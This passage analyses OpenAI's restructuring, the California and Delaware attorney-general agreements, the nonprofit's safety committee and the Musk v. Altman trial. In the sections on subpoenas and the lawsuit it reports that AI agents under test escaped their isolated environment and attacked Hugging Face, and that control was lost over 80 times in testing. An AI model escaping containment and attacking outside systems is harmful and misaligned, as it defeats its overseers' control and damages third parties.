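The nonprofit's stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim on profits above the caps, which would have been worth most if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich. The warrant partly replaces that claim by giving the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The price would have to grow by an average of:

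10^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 16.6% a year

Nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether this was a fair exchange, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the number of shares in the warrant. Jennings had Moelis to check the figures, but Bonta's agreement not to object relied partly on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, whose letter the Economic Security Project publicised, asked Bonta to get an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

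Not For Private Gain raises a different concern about the warrant. The warrant gives the charity a bonus for fast growth, and so a reason to favour speed when caution might be better for humanity, yet the charity's own committee decides whether models are safe to release.

### What California obtained

The only parties to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit. The for-profit company is not a party, so Bonta's surest way to reach its directors is through the nonprofit, which appoints them.

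**Board seats (clause 2).** The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N. While it keeps this stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit's board decides whether to give up the stock.

Other stockholders can remove directors too. Under the company's charter this takes two-thirds of the votes, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted a 26% stake against a removal, the share of the other votes needed would be:

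66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

That is a high barrier, but it would fall to about 78% if new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%.

**Duties to the mission (clause 5).** The nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", as Delaware law defines those duties. The clause gives the beneficiaries no right to sue, so they still depend on an attorney general to enforce the duties. Since *Oberly*, Delaware courts have judged directors of charitable corporations by corporate standards, not the stricter rules for trustees. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court would probably uphold their decision, even if the judge thought it bad for humanity.

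Clause 6 states that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California, which benefit the People of California". Not For Private Gain later summarised this as a commitment to hold assets for Californians' benefit, but the wording is weaker, because it describes an effect of the assets and does not order the directors to favour anyone. The next sentence requires the directors to follow the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is about all of humanity. They could therefore choose to treat tuberculosis in India rather than retrain workers in Los Angeles.

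The rest of the document still shows that Bonta had California's interests in mind. Its preamble mentions jobs, tax revenue and "over a billion dollars" of yearly economic benefit to the state. Clause 1 keeps both headquarters in California, subject to the directors' duties and the mission. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay "right here in California" alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. This is a mild form of the parochialism that Brody described, since a headquarters in San Francisco does little harm to the rest of humanity.

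Under clause 8, OpenAI's directors must decide safety and security questions on the mission alone. They may not weigh investors' profits or any other interest, although PBC law normally requires such balancing. The rule is in the company's charter. Not For Private Gain calls it the most important concession.

Suppose a new model might help people to make a biological weapon, and another three months of testing would cost $5 billion in sales. The directors are not allowed to count the $5 billion as a loss to investors. They could still argue that the delay would harm the mission, because the money would pay for safety research or because a less careful rival would get ahead. A court would find it hard to tell a sincere argument from an excuse. The memorandum also leaves "safety and security issues" largely undefined. For example, lobbying against a safety law could have large effects on humanity,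 but the clause does not clearly cover it.

**The safety committee (clauses 9 to 11).** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

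This committee can stop a model without replacing any directors, which the trustees of Anthropic's trust cannot do. But OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out much of the committee's authority, and the nonprofit can change that authority if it gives the attorney general advance notice.

Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to notify California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in writing at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of the headquarters out of California. Bonta cannot block any of these himself and would have to persuade a judge to stop them.

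Three weeks is a short time for an attorney general to act. Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring, and Pennsylvania's attorney general needed about six weeks from the first news of the Hershey sale to get an injunction. Clause 20 helps because the 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the important facts, and it lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the 21-day rule applies to changes in who controls OpenAI and for what purpose, so it does not require notice before a dangerous release.

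Under clause 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about the memorandum. Delaware law still governs directors' duties, but OpenAI can no longer object to a California court hearing a case about its commitments to California. The clause does not help members of the public, who are not parties. The parties can end the agreement at any time by written consent (clause 27), and no one else has a say. A later attorney general who wanted to please OpenAI could therefore release it from these commitments as quietly as the friend released the trustee of the seed bank, although the ordinary law of charities would still apply.

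### Delaware's terms

Jennings obtained most of the same commitments, including control of board seats, safety decisions based only on the mission, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of major changes. Her terms neither require OpenAI to stay in California nor mention benefits to Californians, so they fit a charity for humanity better.

Delaware has its own local interests, since many companies incorporate there and the state wants to keep them. The Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) stressed that OpenAI had always called Delaware "its corporate home". Delaware's Senator Chris Coons described the nonprofit as "focusing on Americans' best interests" in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), although the nonprofit's purpose does not single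 out Americans.

With two enforcers, OpenAI cannot escape both sets of terms by winning over one official, but each official may wait for the other to act.

### The first year

Some of the safeguards worked. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that the nonprofit can restrain the company, though Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI has not published the details.

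In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of the commitments. The table gives its verdicts on seven.

| Commitment | Verdict, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant |
| Safety committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| Directors decide safety on the mission alone | Potentially noncompliant |
| Company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
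| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined |
| Company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined |

"Potentially" matters because outsiders can read the company's charter but can't see what its directors discuss. The group also opposes the restructuring, but it gave OpenAI credit where the evidence allowed, and its main complaint was that too little information was public to judge.

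The overlap between the two boards is the weakest part of the structure. When the restructuring took effect, every director except Kolter sat on both. At the time, CalMatters asked OpenAI what would keep the nonprofit independent and got no reply. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have another director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named the safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the first year, calls this "the bare minimum". That is true of the number, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards, but Christiano has the expertise in the nonprofit's safety duties that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director in 2025.

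Directors who sit on both boards have to monitor themselves. If the company's board decided to release a model early, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the directors who voted for it, but nine of its eleven members would be judging a board they also sit on. Clause 21 requires those nine to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each board, which may remind them of the conflict but cannot remove it.

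Some directors and executives also had financial interests in other companies. The *Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. Under *Oberly*, such a deal can stand if disinterested directors approved it or if it was fair, so the shareholdings alone do not prove wrongdoing. Because OpenAI's company rather than the nonprofit made the contract, an attorney general would probably have to start by asking why the nonprofit had not challenged it.

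The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony reasonably describes who does the research, but it conflicts with the memorandum on who is responsible, because the memorandum gives the final say on safety to a committee of the nonprofit.

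The grants have also started slowly. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of a stake then worth nearly $200 billion. The OpenAI nonprofit is not subject to the American rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be about $10 billion.

Campaigners disagree about whether the mission has changed. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no change since then. Both may be right, because the *Report Card* is about the wording of a mission statement around the time of the deal, while the memorandum fixes the purpose as stated in the nonprofit's certificate when the deal closed.

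OpenAI has also weakened some of the safety promises that a state can punish it for breaking. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers models the company uses internally and requires it to stop development at certain levels of danger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, which penalises developers that break their own published rules. The second framework mostly covers released models and, according to Not For Private Gain, omits the duty to stop development. OpenAI can therefore break some of its stronger promises without risking an SB 53 penalty.

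OpenAI has answered its critics mainly by pointing to its safety measures. It paused some training, announced new safeguards and said that the nonprofit's committee would oversee its investigation of a security failure that summer. In April 2026 it also urged both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

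### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety committee's role in the decisions that led to this is not public. If nobody had told the committee about earlier warning signs, its power to intervene was of little use. If it knew and did nothing, its members may have neglected their duties to the mission.

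Those are questions for a charity's supervisor, but officials with no special power over OpenAI's charity also acted. The Alabama Attorney General issued a subpoena in August. Bonta's investigation became public in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

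Delaware followed with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported it on 2 November. A subpoena does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, but it gives Jennings a way to find out what the nonprofit's directors knew, which she would need to show that they had failed humanity.

On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from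 them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta describes that engagement very differently, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Under clause 18 of the memorandum, OpenAI must make senior staff available to meet his office every quarter and give it "timely information about its operations". If his allegation is true, he did not get the facts he needed about the most serious safety failure since the deal, despite a year of such meetings.

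### The choice of claim

The complaint's first page cites two California statutes. One is the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisance, a harm to the community at large that a court can order the person responsible to end. The page does not cite the state's charity supervision statute or mention breach of charitable trust. The opening paragraphs call OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and do not mention the memorandum, the safety committee or the charitable mission.

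Bonta could still bring those matters into the case. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, which could include charity law, and the memorandum could serve as evidence of what OpenAI had promised about safety. But a state can bring the claims he put first against an ordinary business. The Florida Attorney General, who does not supervise the OpenAI nonprofit, had brought claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance against OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users.

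There are good practical reasons for the choice. To show a breach of charitable duty, Bonta would have to prove what the nonprofit's directors knew and that their response fell below Delaware's lenient standard. To show that OpenAI misled the public, he can compare its statements about safeguards with what happened. The consumer claim also lets him sue the company directly. And a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's testing was deceptive or dangerous, which is far easier than deciding whether it was good for humanity.

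The choice may also reflect how Bonta's office works. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among the lawyers listed on the complaint, which suggests that a different team brought the case. A charity claim would also have been more awkward for Bonta, because he would have had to argue that safeguards he negotiated had failed within a year. Neither point proves the reason for his choice.

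The claims also affect who gets the money. In a charity case, directors who had caused a loss would have to repay the charity. Civil penalties under California's unfair competition law go to public funds in the state, and here the charity is a defendant. Even if the company paid the full amount, a nonprofit with a 26% stake would indirectly bear about $260 million of every $1 billion. An attorney general whose job includes protecting assets held for humanity is therefore asking a court for orders that could reduce those assets.

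The suit may still be worthwhile if it makes OpenAI's testing safer, since people everywhere would benefit. But Bonta brought it for the People of the State of California and could settle it on terms that satisfied them. He reserved all his rights in the memorandum, so he can still sue over the charitable mission. Jennings can also sue over it.

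## Musk v. Altman: a donor tries to enforce the promise

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can still sue over OpenAI's charitable mission, but a donor brought the case that went to trial. Elon Musk helped found the OpenAI nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and two fellow founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in federal court in California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor could bring such a claim. In May 2026 she dismissed Musk's claim because he had waited too long, so she did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

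### Who else may sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a minority of a medical college's trustees sued the majority, who wanted the college to give up osteopathy. The California Supreme Court held that a person with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, meaning a stake distinct enough from the general public's, may sue too. The court saw no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power", according to Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

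The court in *Holt* also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, a worry Chancellor Marvel later had about Howard Hughes's medical institute. Trustees posed less of a danger because they are few and already have a duty to manage the charity.

Donors are usually few as well, but they have no duty to the charity and may want something bad for it. *Holt* did not settle their position. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to support basic research. If UCLA broke the terms, the money was to go to another Californian medical school. The donor complained that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified, and UCLA replied that only the attorney general could sue. California's Court of Appeal let the donor sue, because the attorney general's power did not take away a donor's standing "in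 this type of case".

The American Law Institute's second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust merely because he had created it. Section 94 of the third Restatement, published in 2012, lists the settlor among those who can sue, alongside the attorney general, trustees and people with a special interest. The commentary explains that society should honour donors' reasonable expectations and that charitable trusts need more enforcement.

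### Asking to sue in the public's name

Someone without a special interest can ask the attorney general for permission to sue as a relator. This requirement lets the attorney general screen out harassing suits before they start. The relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general can take it over or end it. This route is no help to someone who thinks the attorney general is neglecting the charity.

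Musk applied with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for him. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that Bonta refused their application in a decision served on 14 April 2025. Reuters reported that Bonta's office did not see how Musk's lawsuit served the state's public interest.

Bonta had good reason to be wary. Musk owned xAI, his co-plaintiff and a competitor of OpenAI, and two months earlier he had led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI. Making him a relator would have let a man who had just tried to buy the disputed assets sue in the state's name. But the refusal did not show that his complaint was wrong, and Bonta was investigating the same restructuring himself.

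Without the state's permission, Musk needed standing of his own. A charity's directors can sue on its behalf, but he had left the board in February 2018, six years before he sued. *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) did not help him, because the California Supreme Court there let a director continue after her term ended with a case she had filed while in office. He therefore had to rely on his position as a donor.

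### The money and its terms

Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. At first he gave through YC.org, a charity that passed donations on while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. After that he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction, but the sponsor owns the money, so the donor can only advise where it should go. But nobody in the case identified a time when a sponsor had failed to follow Musk's instructions.

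Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, meaning others could freely use its technology. His evidence included his testimony, OpenAI's founding documents and emails. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a business three months later, "then it was a lie".

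But Musk had also considered making OpenAI a business, and had proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". At trial, Altman and Brockman said he had demanded control and stopped funding the nonprofit when they refused.

Early in the case, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring until trial, and she refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the emails "highly suggestive" but thought that whether anyone had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up". According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the whole case would depend on that question.

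She also thought the possible harm to the public from an unlawful conversion was serious enough to justify a trial that autumn. But OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the trial did not begin until April 2026. Musk therefore had to ask her to undo a completed deal, which is much harder for a judge to order than a delay.

### OpenAI's case against donor standing

OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers that October to reject Musk's claims without a trial. It argued that under California law a donor could sue only if he had kept a reversionary interest, a right to get the money back if the charity broke his terms. Musk had disclaimed that right. OpenAI cited a California appeal court's statement in *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007) that a settlor without a reversionary interest lacks standing, and two federal decisions to the same effect. It added that no California court had adopted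 the third Restatement's rule on settlors, and that a federal court must apply existing state law without predicting how it might change.

Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. She pointed out that the money in *L.B. Research* would have gone to another medical school rather than back to the donor, so the donor lacked the kind of interest that OpenAI said was necessary. California courts had also treated the third Restatement as an update of the second, which they already followed, and she saw no need for them to adopt it phrase by phrase. She held that Musk had standing both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest.

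Her answer on *L.B. Research* is good, but OpenAI had the better argument about the state of California law. She did not discuss *Patton* in her order, and the main California case she cited for updating the rule concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust, not a donor. The ruling is easier to defend as a way to increase enforcement than as a description of what California's courts had already decided. As a trial judge's decision, it does not bind other courts.

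OpenAI next objected that Musk had not legally given it the money. It argued that Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the money when they passed it on, so they were the settlors of any trust. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeal court stopped a donor from suing over the fees that his donor-advised fund charged. Federal courts hear claims only from people with a concrete injury of their own, and Pinkert had no right to decide how the fund paid its fees.

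Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money, and because he had already used his right to advise to direct it there. She also warned that the rule OpenAI proposed would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. The concern is real, because Vanguard has little reason to pay for a lawsuit over whether OpenAI publishes its models.

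Still, Musk's position was awkward because he had taken a tax deduction on the basis that his gifts to the funds were unconditional, and was now claiming that the same money had reached OpenAI with conditions attached. The judge's reasoning explains why a donor should be able to sue in this situation better than it explains how he could attach conditions to money he no longer owned.

OpenAI also argued that Delaware law should govern a Delaware charity. It said that section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which lists who may sue a nonprofit, had never been applied to a corporation from another state. Gonzalez Rogers applied the statute anyway, because OpenAI had its headquarters and built up its charitable assets in California.

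### A gift with terms or a gift to the cause

Musk still had to prove that his gifts had created a trust. Under the third Restatement, money given outright to a charity for its general purposes does not create one, but money given for a specific purpose does. A donor can therefore use section 94 if he gives to a hospital for medical research, but not if he simply gives to the hospital.

OpenAI said Musk had given to the cause in general. His supposed conditions repeated commitments it had already made to everyone in its public documents. Its tax filings and audited accounts showed no restricted donations, and Musk had not objected to them. Its founding certificate also promised less than he claimed, since it said only that OpenAI would "seek to open source" its technology "when applicable". In 2020 OpenAI replaced those words with a promise to seek to distribute the technology for the public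 benefit.

Gonzalez Rogers replied that a donor's terms do not have to differ from the charity's mission. A gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though the hospital does such research anyway. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached his two terms, so she left the question for the trial.

The difference between a donor's terms and the charity's mission is especially important when the intended beneficiary is humanity. A California charitable corporation holds all its property for its stated purposes, whether or not a donor attached conditions, and OpenAI's lawyers cited a 1953 case for this rule. The attorney general can enforce those purposes, while a donor who proves he attached terms can enforce those terms, which may be narrower than the mission or conflict with it.

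Suppose OpenAI trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Humanity would be safer if OpenAI kept it private, but a donor who had given money on condition that everything be open source could sue to have it published. OpenAI could also have met both of Musk's conditions, by remaining a pure nonprofit and publishing all its work, and still endangered people by testing its models carelessly. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing did not obviously break either condition.

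The trial reflected this limit. When Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers said that existential risk was outside the trial's scope. The court would therefore not decide whether OpenAI was endangering humanity.

Another problem is that the donor who sues controls the case. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims against OpenAI. He did not need the public's permission. Other donors had given more than 70% of the roughly $133 million in charitable contributions that OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020, but they had no say in how he ran the case.

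In his favour, Musk sought the money for the nonprofit rather than for himself. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, he wanted it to receive up to $134 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the judge to undo the restructuring. The sum was about 3,500 times what he had given, because his expert traced part of OpenAI's later value to his donations. Removing the two men and undoing the restructuring could also have badly disrupted a competitor of Musk's company xAI.

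Musk's lawsuit also made public some facts that had been hard to find. OpenAI testified that it had moved all of the nonprofit's employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed by then, to the for-profit company. Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. An attorney general could use this evidence in a separate case.

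### The verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory because Gonzalez Rogers had the final say on the claims. She also split the trial so that the question of OpenAI's liability came before questions about remedies.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

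Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as her own the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026).

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the result "a substantive one", because in his view Musk had held his claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor. Musk called it "a calendar technicality", The American Bazaar reports. Savitt was right that the timing depended on disputed facts, including what Musk had known, and that the jury did not accept Musk's account of them. Savitt also told reporters that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury made no finding about that, and nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust.

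Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would find an appeal difficult, since appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if he won on timing, OpenAI could still argue that he had no standing.

The case also continued in the trial court, because Gonzalez Rogers had put Musk's antitrust claims into a second phase. Musk's lawyers were preparing for both that phase and an appeal, according to Swift (2026) in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider those claims, according to Swift and Wilts (2026) in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. An appeal normally has to wait for a final judgment on every claim, unless the judge enters one on part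 of the case. Coverage up to the July order mentions neither a final judgment nor a filed appeal.

### How late was Musk?

A limitation period starts when a claim arises, but for the claims in this case, California law could delay the start until the claimant discovered the wrong or had reason to discover it. Subtracting the limitation period from the filing date gives a cut-off. If Musk had discovered the wrong, or had reason to discover it, before that date, he sued too late.

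| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk brought it | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Helping the breach, against Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Musk had several warnings before the August 2021 cut-off. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018. When OpenAI announced the company on 11 March 2019, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

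He replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he had not known how far it had gone until Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the caps on their profits were, or how much property had left the nonprofit. Musk called the caps "illusory". Microsoft's 2023 deal supports him to some extent, because it let Microsoft take up to $60 billion and raised that limit by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases the limit would have been:

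$60 billion × 1.2^10 ≈ $372 billion

Gonzalez Rogers had thought this account plausible enough to send to a jury. The verdict is still easy to understand, since the limitation period can start before a claimant knows every detail. OpenAI cited a California case holding that it is enough to know facts that ought to raise suspicion and prompt an investigation. Musk's 2020 comment suggests he was already suspicious by then.

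But the rule makes gradual changes hard to challenge. In March 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the new company, and OpenAI said the mission would come ahead of investors' returns, so a judge might well have told a donor who sued then that nothing had gone wrong yet. But a donor who waited to see whether the nonprofit kept its word risked losing the right to sue.

### The attorney general's ten years

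California's attorney general has much longer, since section 12596 of the Government Code allows him to sue trustees, other holders of charitable property and charitable corporations within ten years after a claim arises. The table counts both limits from the date of each event, assuming the event was a breach and the claimant knew about it at once.

| Event | Private claim for breach of trust | Attorney general's claim |
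|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces the for-profit company, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| OpenAI completes its restructuring, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

The verdict against Musk therefore does not stop Bonta or a successor from suing over the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property. The attorney general was not a party to Musk's case, and his claim would be about OpenAI's purpose rather than the terms of one donor's gift, so he would not have to prove that Musk had attached any conditions.

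The ten-year limit in section 12596 leaves several questions open. If OpenAI moved property out of the nonprofit in stages, the parties could dispute when a claim arose. It is also unclear whether a relator would get ten years, since the relator brings the case but in the public's name. The section plainly covers the OpenAI nonprofit, but a claim against Microsoft, which is not a charity, might have to meet a shorter limit.

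Even if a claim were brought in time, a judge in 2028 would find it very hard to return technology to the nonprofit after investors had put in many billions of dollars and employees had built new models on it. OpenAI would also point out that Bonta had reviewed the restructuring and agreed not to oppose it. The judge would be more likely to order the company to pay the charity, or to strengthen the nonprofit's control, than to restore OpenAI to what it was in 2019.

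## The cases compared, and ways to strengthen enforcement

Musk had the money and the will to sue OpenAI, but he sued too late. Enforcement can fail at several other points, and the table compares the main disputes on six of them.

| Case | Who could go to court? | Did they know enough? | Did they want to act? | Could they afford it? | Could a judge recognise a breach? | Did a remedy come in time? |
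|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross of California | State officials | Yes | Yes, from 1993 | Yes | Probably, but no court ruled | For the money, not for the insurer's mission |
| Hershey trust | Attorney general | Yes | Yes, for the town's sake | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, in about six weeks |
| Smithson's bequest | Nobody | Yes | Adams did | Not tested | Yes | After eight years |
| South West Africa | Nobody, the court held in 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the court did not rule on it | No |
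| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and some stockholders | Anthropic would | Often not | Yes | Only in a clear case | Not tested |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Two attorneys general | Mostly | Yes, but they settled | Yes | Not tested | Before the deal closed |
| *Musk v. Altman* | A donor | Yes, years before he sued | Yes, but he owned a competitor | Yes | Perhaps, on his two terms | No |

In most of these disputes somebody wanted to act, but the people who cared most about the purpose often had no right to sue. Neither John Quincy Adams nor Hershey's former pupils had one. Those who had the right often had other interests as well. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor, Musk owned a competitor, and Anthropic's stockholders expect to profit from its models.

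Officials did best when the other side needed their consent. Blue Cross could not convert without approval, and OpenAI stood to lose billions if it could not restructure, so both improved their offers without a trial. Musk had to ask a judge to undo a finished deal, Ethiopia and Liberia sued a trustee already in possession, and both suits failed.

The answers on cost are misleading, because disputes that nobody can afford to start leave little record. In 2013–14, sixteen attorney general's offices had less than one full-time post for charities, and we don't know what violations they missed.

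### A purpose too wide to breach

Enforcers with more money and better motives would still have to persuade a judge that someone had broken the promise, which is very hard when the promise is to benefit all of humanity.

Suppose OpenAI's directors have to decide whether to release a new model now or test it for another six months. They estimate that releasing it now would save 100,000 lives through faster medical research. But there is some probability, p, that the model would help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. On a simple count of lives, an early release benefits humanity if:

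p × 10,000,000 < 100,000, or p < 1%

If the directors put p at 0.5% and their critics put it at 2%, nobody can measure p to settle the disagreement. A judge might prefer the critics' estimate, but could hardly hold that the directors breached their duty by believing their own.

Real decisions are harder than this, because the directors also have to compare unlike things, such as cheap tutoring in poor countries and lost jobs in rich ones, or people alive now and people not yet born. The mission includes no rule for how much weight to give each.

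They can also count indirect benefits. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, anticipated OpenAI's argument that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors do. If a court accepted that argument, almost anything that made OpenAI richer or faster would serve the mission, including the racing that the mission was meant to prevent. The letter replied with a list of OpenAI's safety failures. That is a fair answer in public debate, but in court it would require a judge to rank AI companies by how good they are for humanity, when most of those companies would not be before the court.

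A judge can more easily tell whether a narrower purpose has been breached. In *Holt*, the case about the osteopathic college, California's attorney general had declined to act because he thought the changes would not harm the public. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *In re Trust of Mary Baker Eddy* (2019), the California court held that he had applied the wrong test. The college had to use its property for the purposes it was given for, so even a harmless or useful change could be a breach. For OpenAI, the two tests are nearly the same, because whatever is good for the public in general is arguably also good for humanity. Its mission therefore lacks the protection that a purpose as narrow as osteopathy had.

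Even a purpose this wide can be breached. OpenAI's certificate rules out private gain, so a director who took a bribe would be in breach. Under *Oberly*, an action is also beyond a charity's powers if it poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals. Not for Private Gain argued that giving up control of the company would be such a threat. It compared this to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943. This argument is the best way to use a wide purpose in court, because the judge has to find only that the charity is giving away its means of pursuing the purpose, and doesn't have to decide what is best for humanity.

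Many charities manage with wide purposes. Howard Hughes's medical institute is one, but its purpose named an activity, and its trustees did not answer to investors who would profit from a generous reading of it. OpenAI's company has such investors. Most of its important decisions will fall well short of bribery or a sale of control. Its directors will be informed and able to cite the good of humanity for either choice, so a court will probably find no breach.

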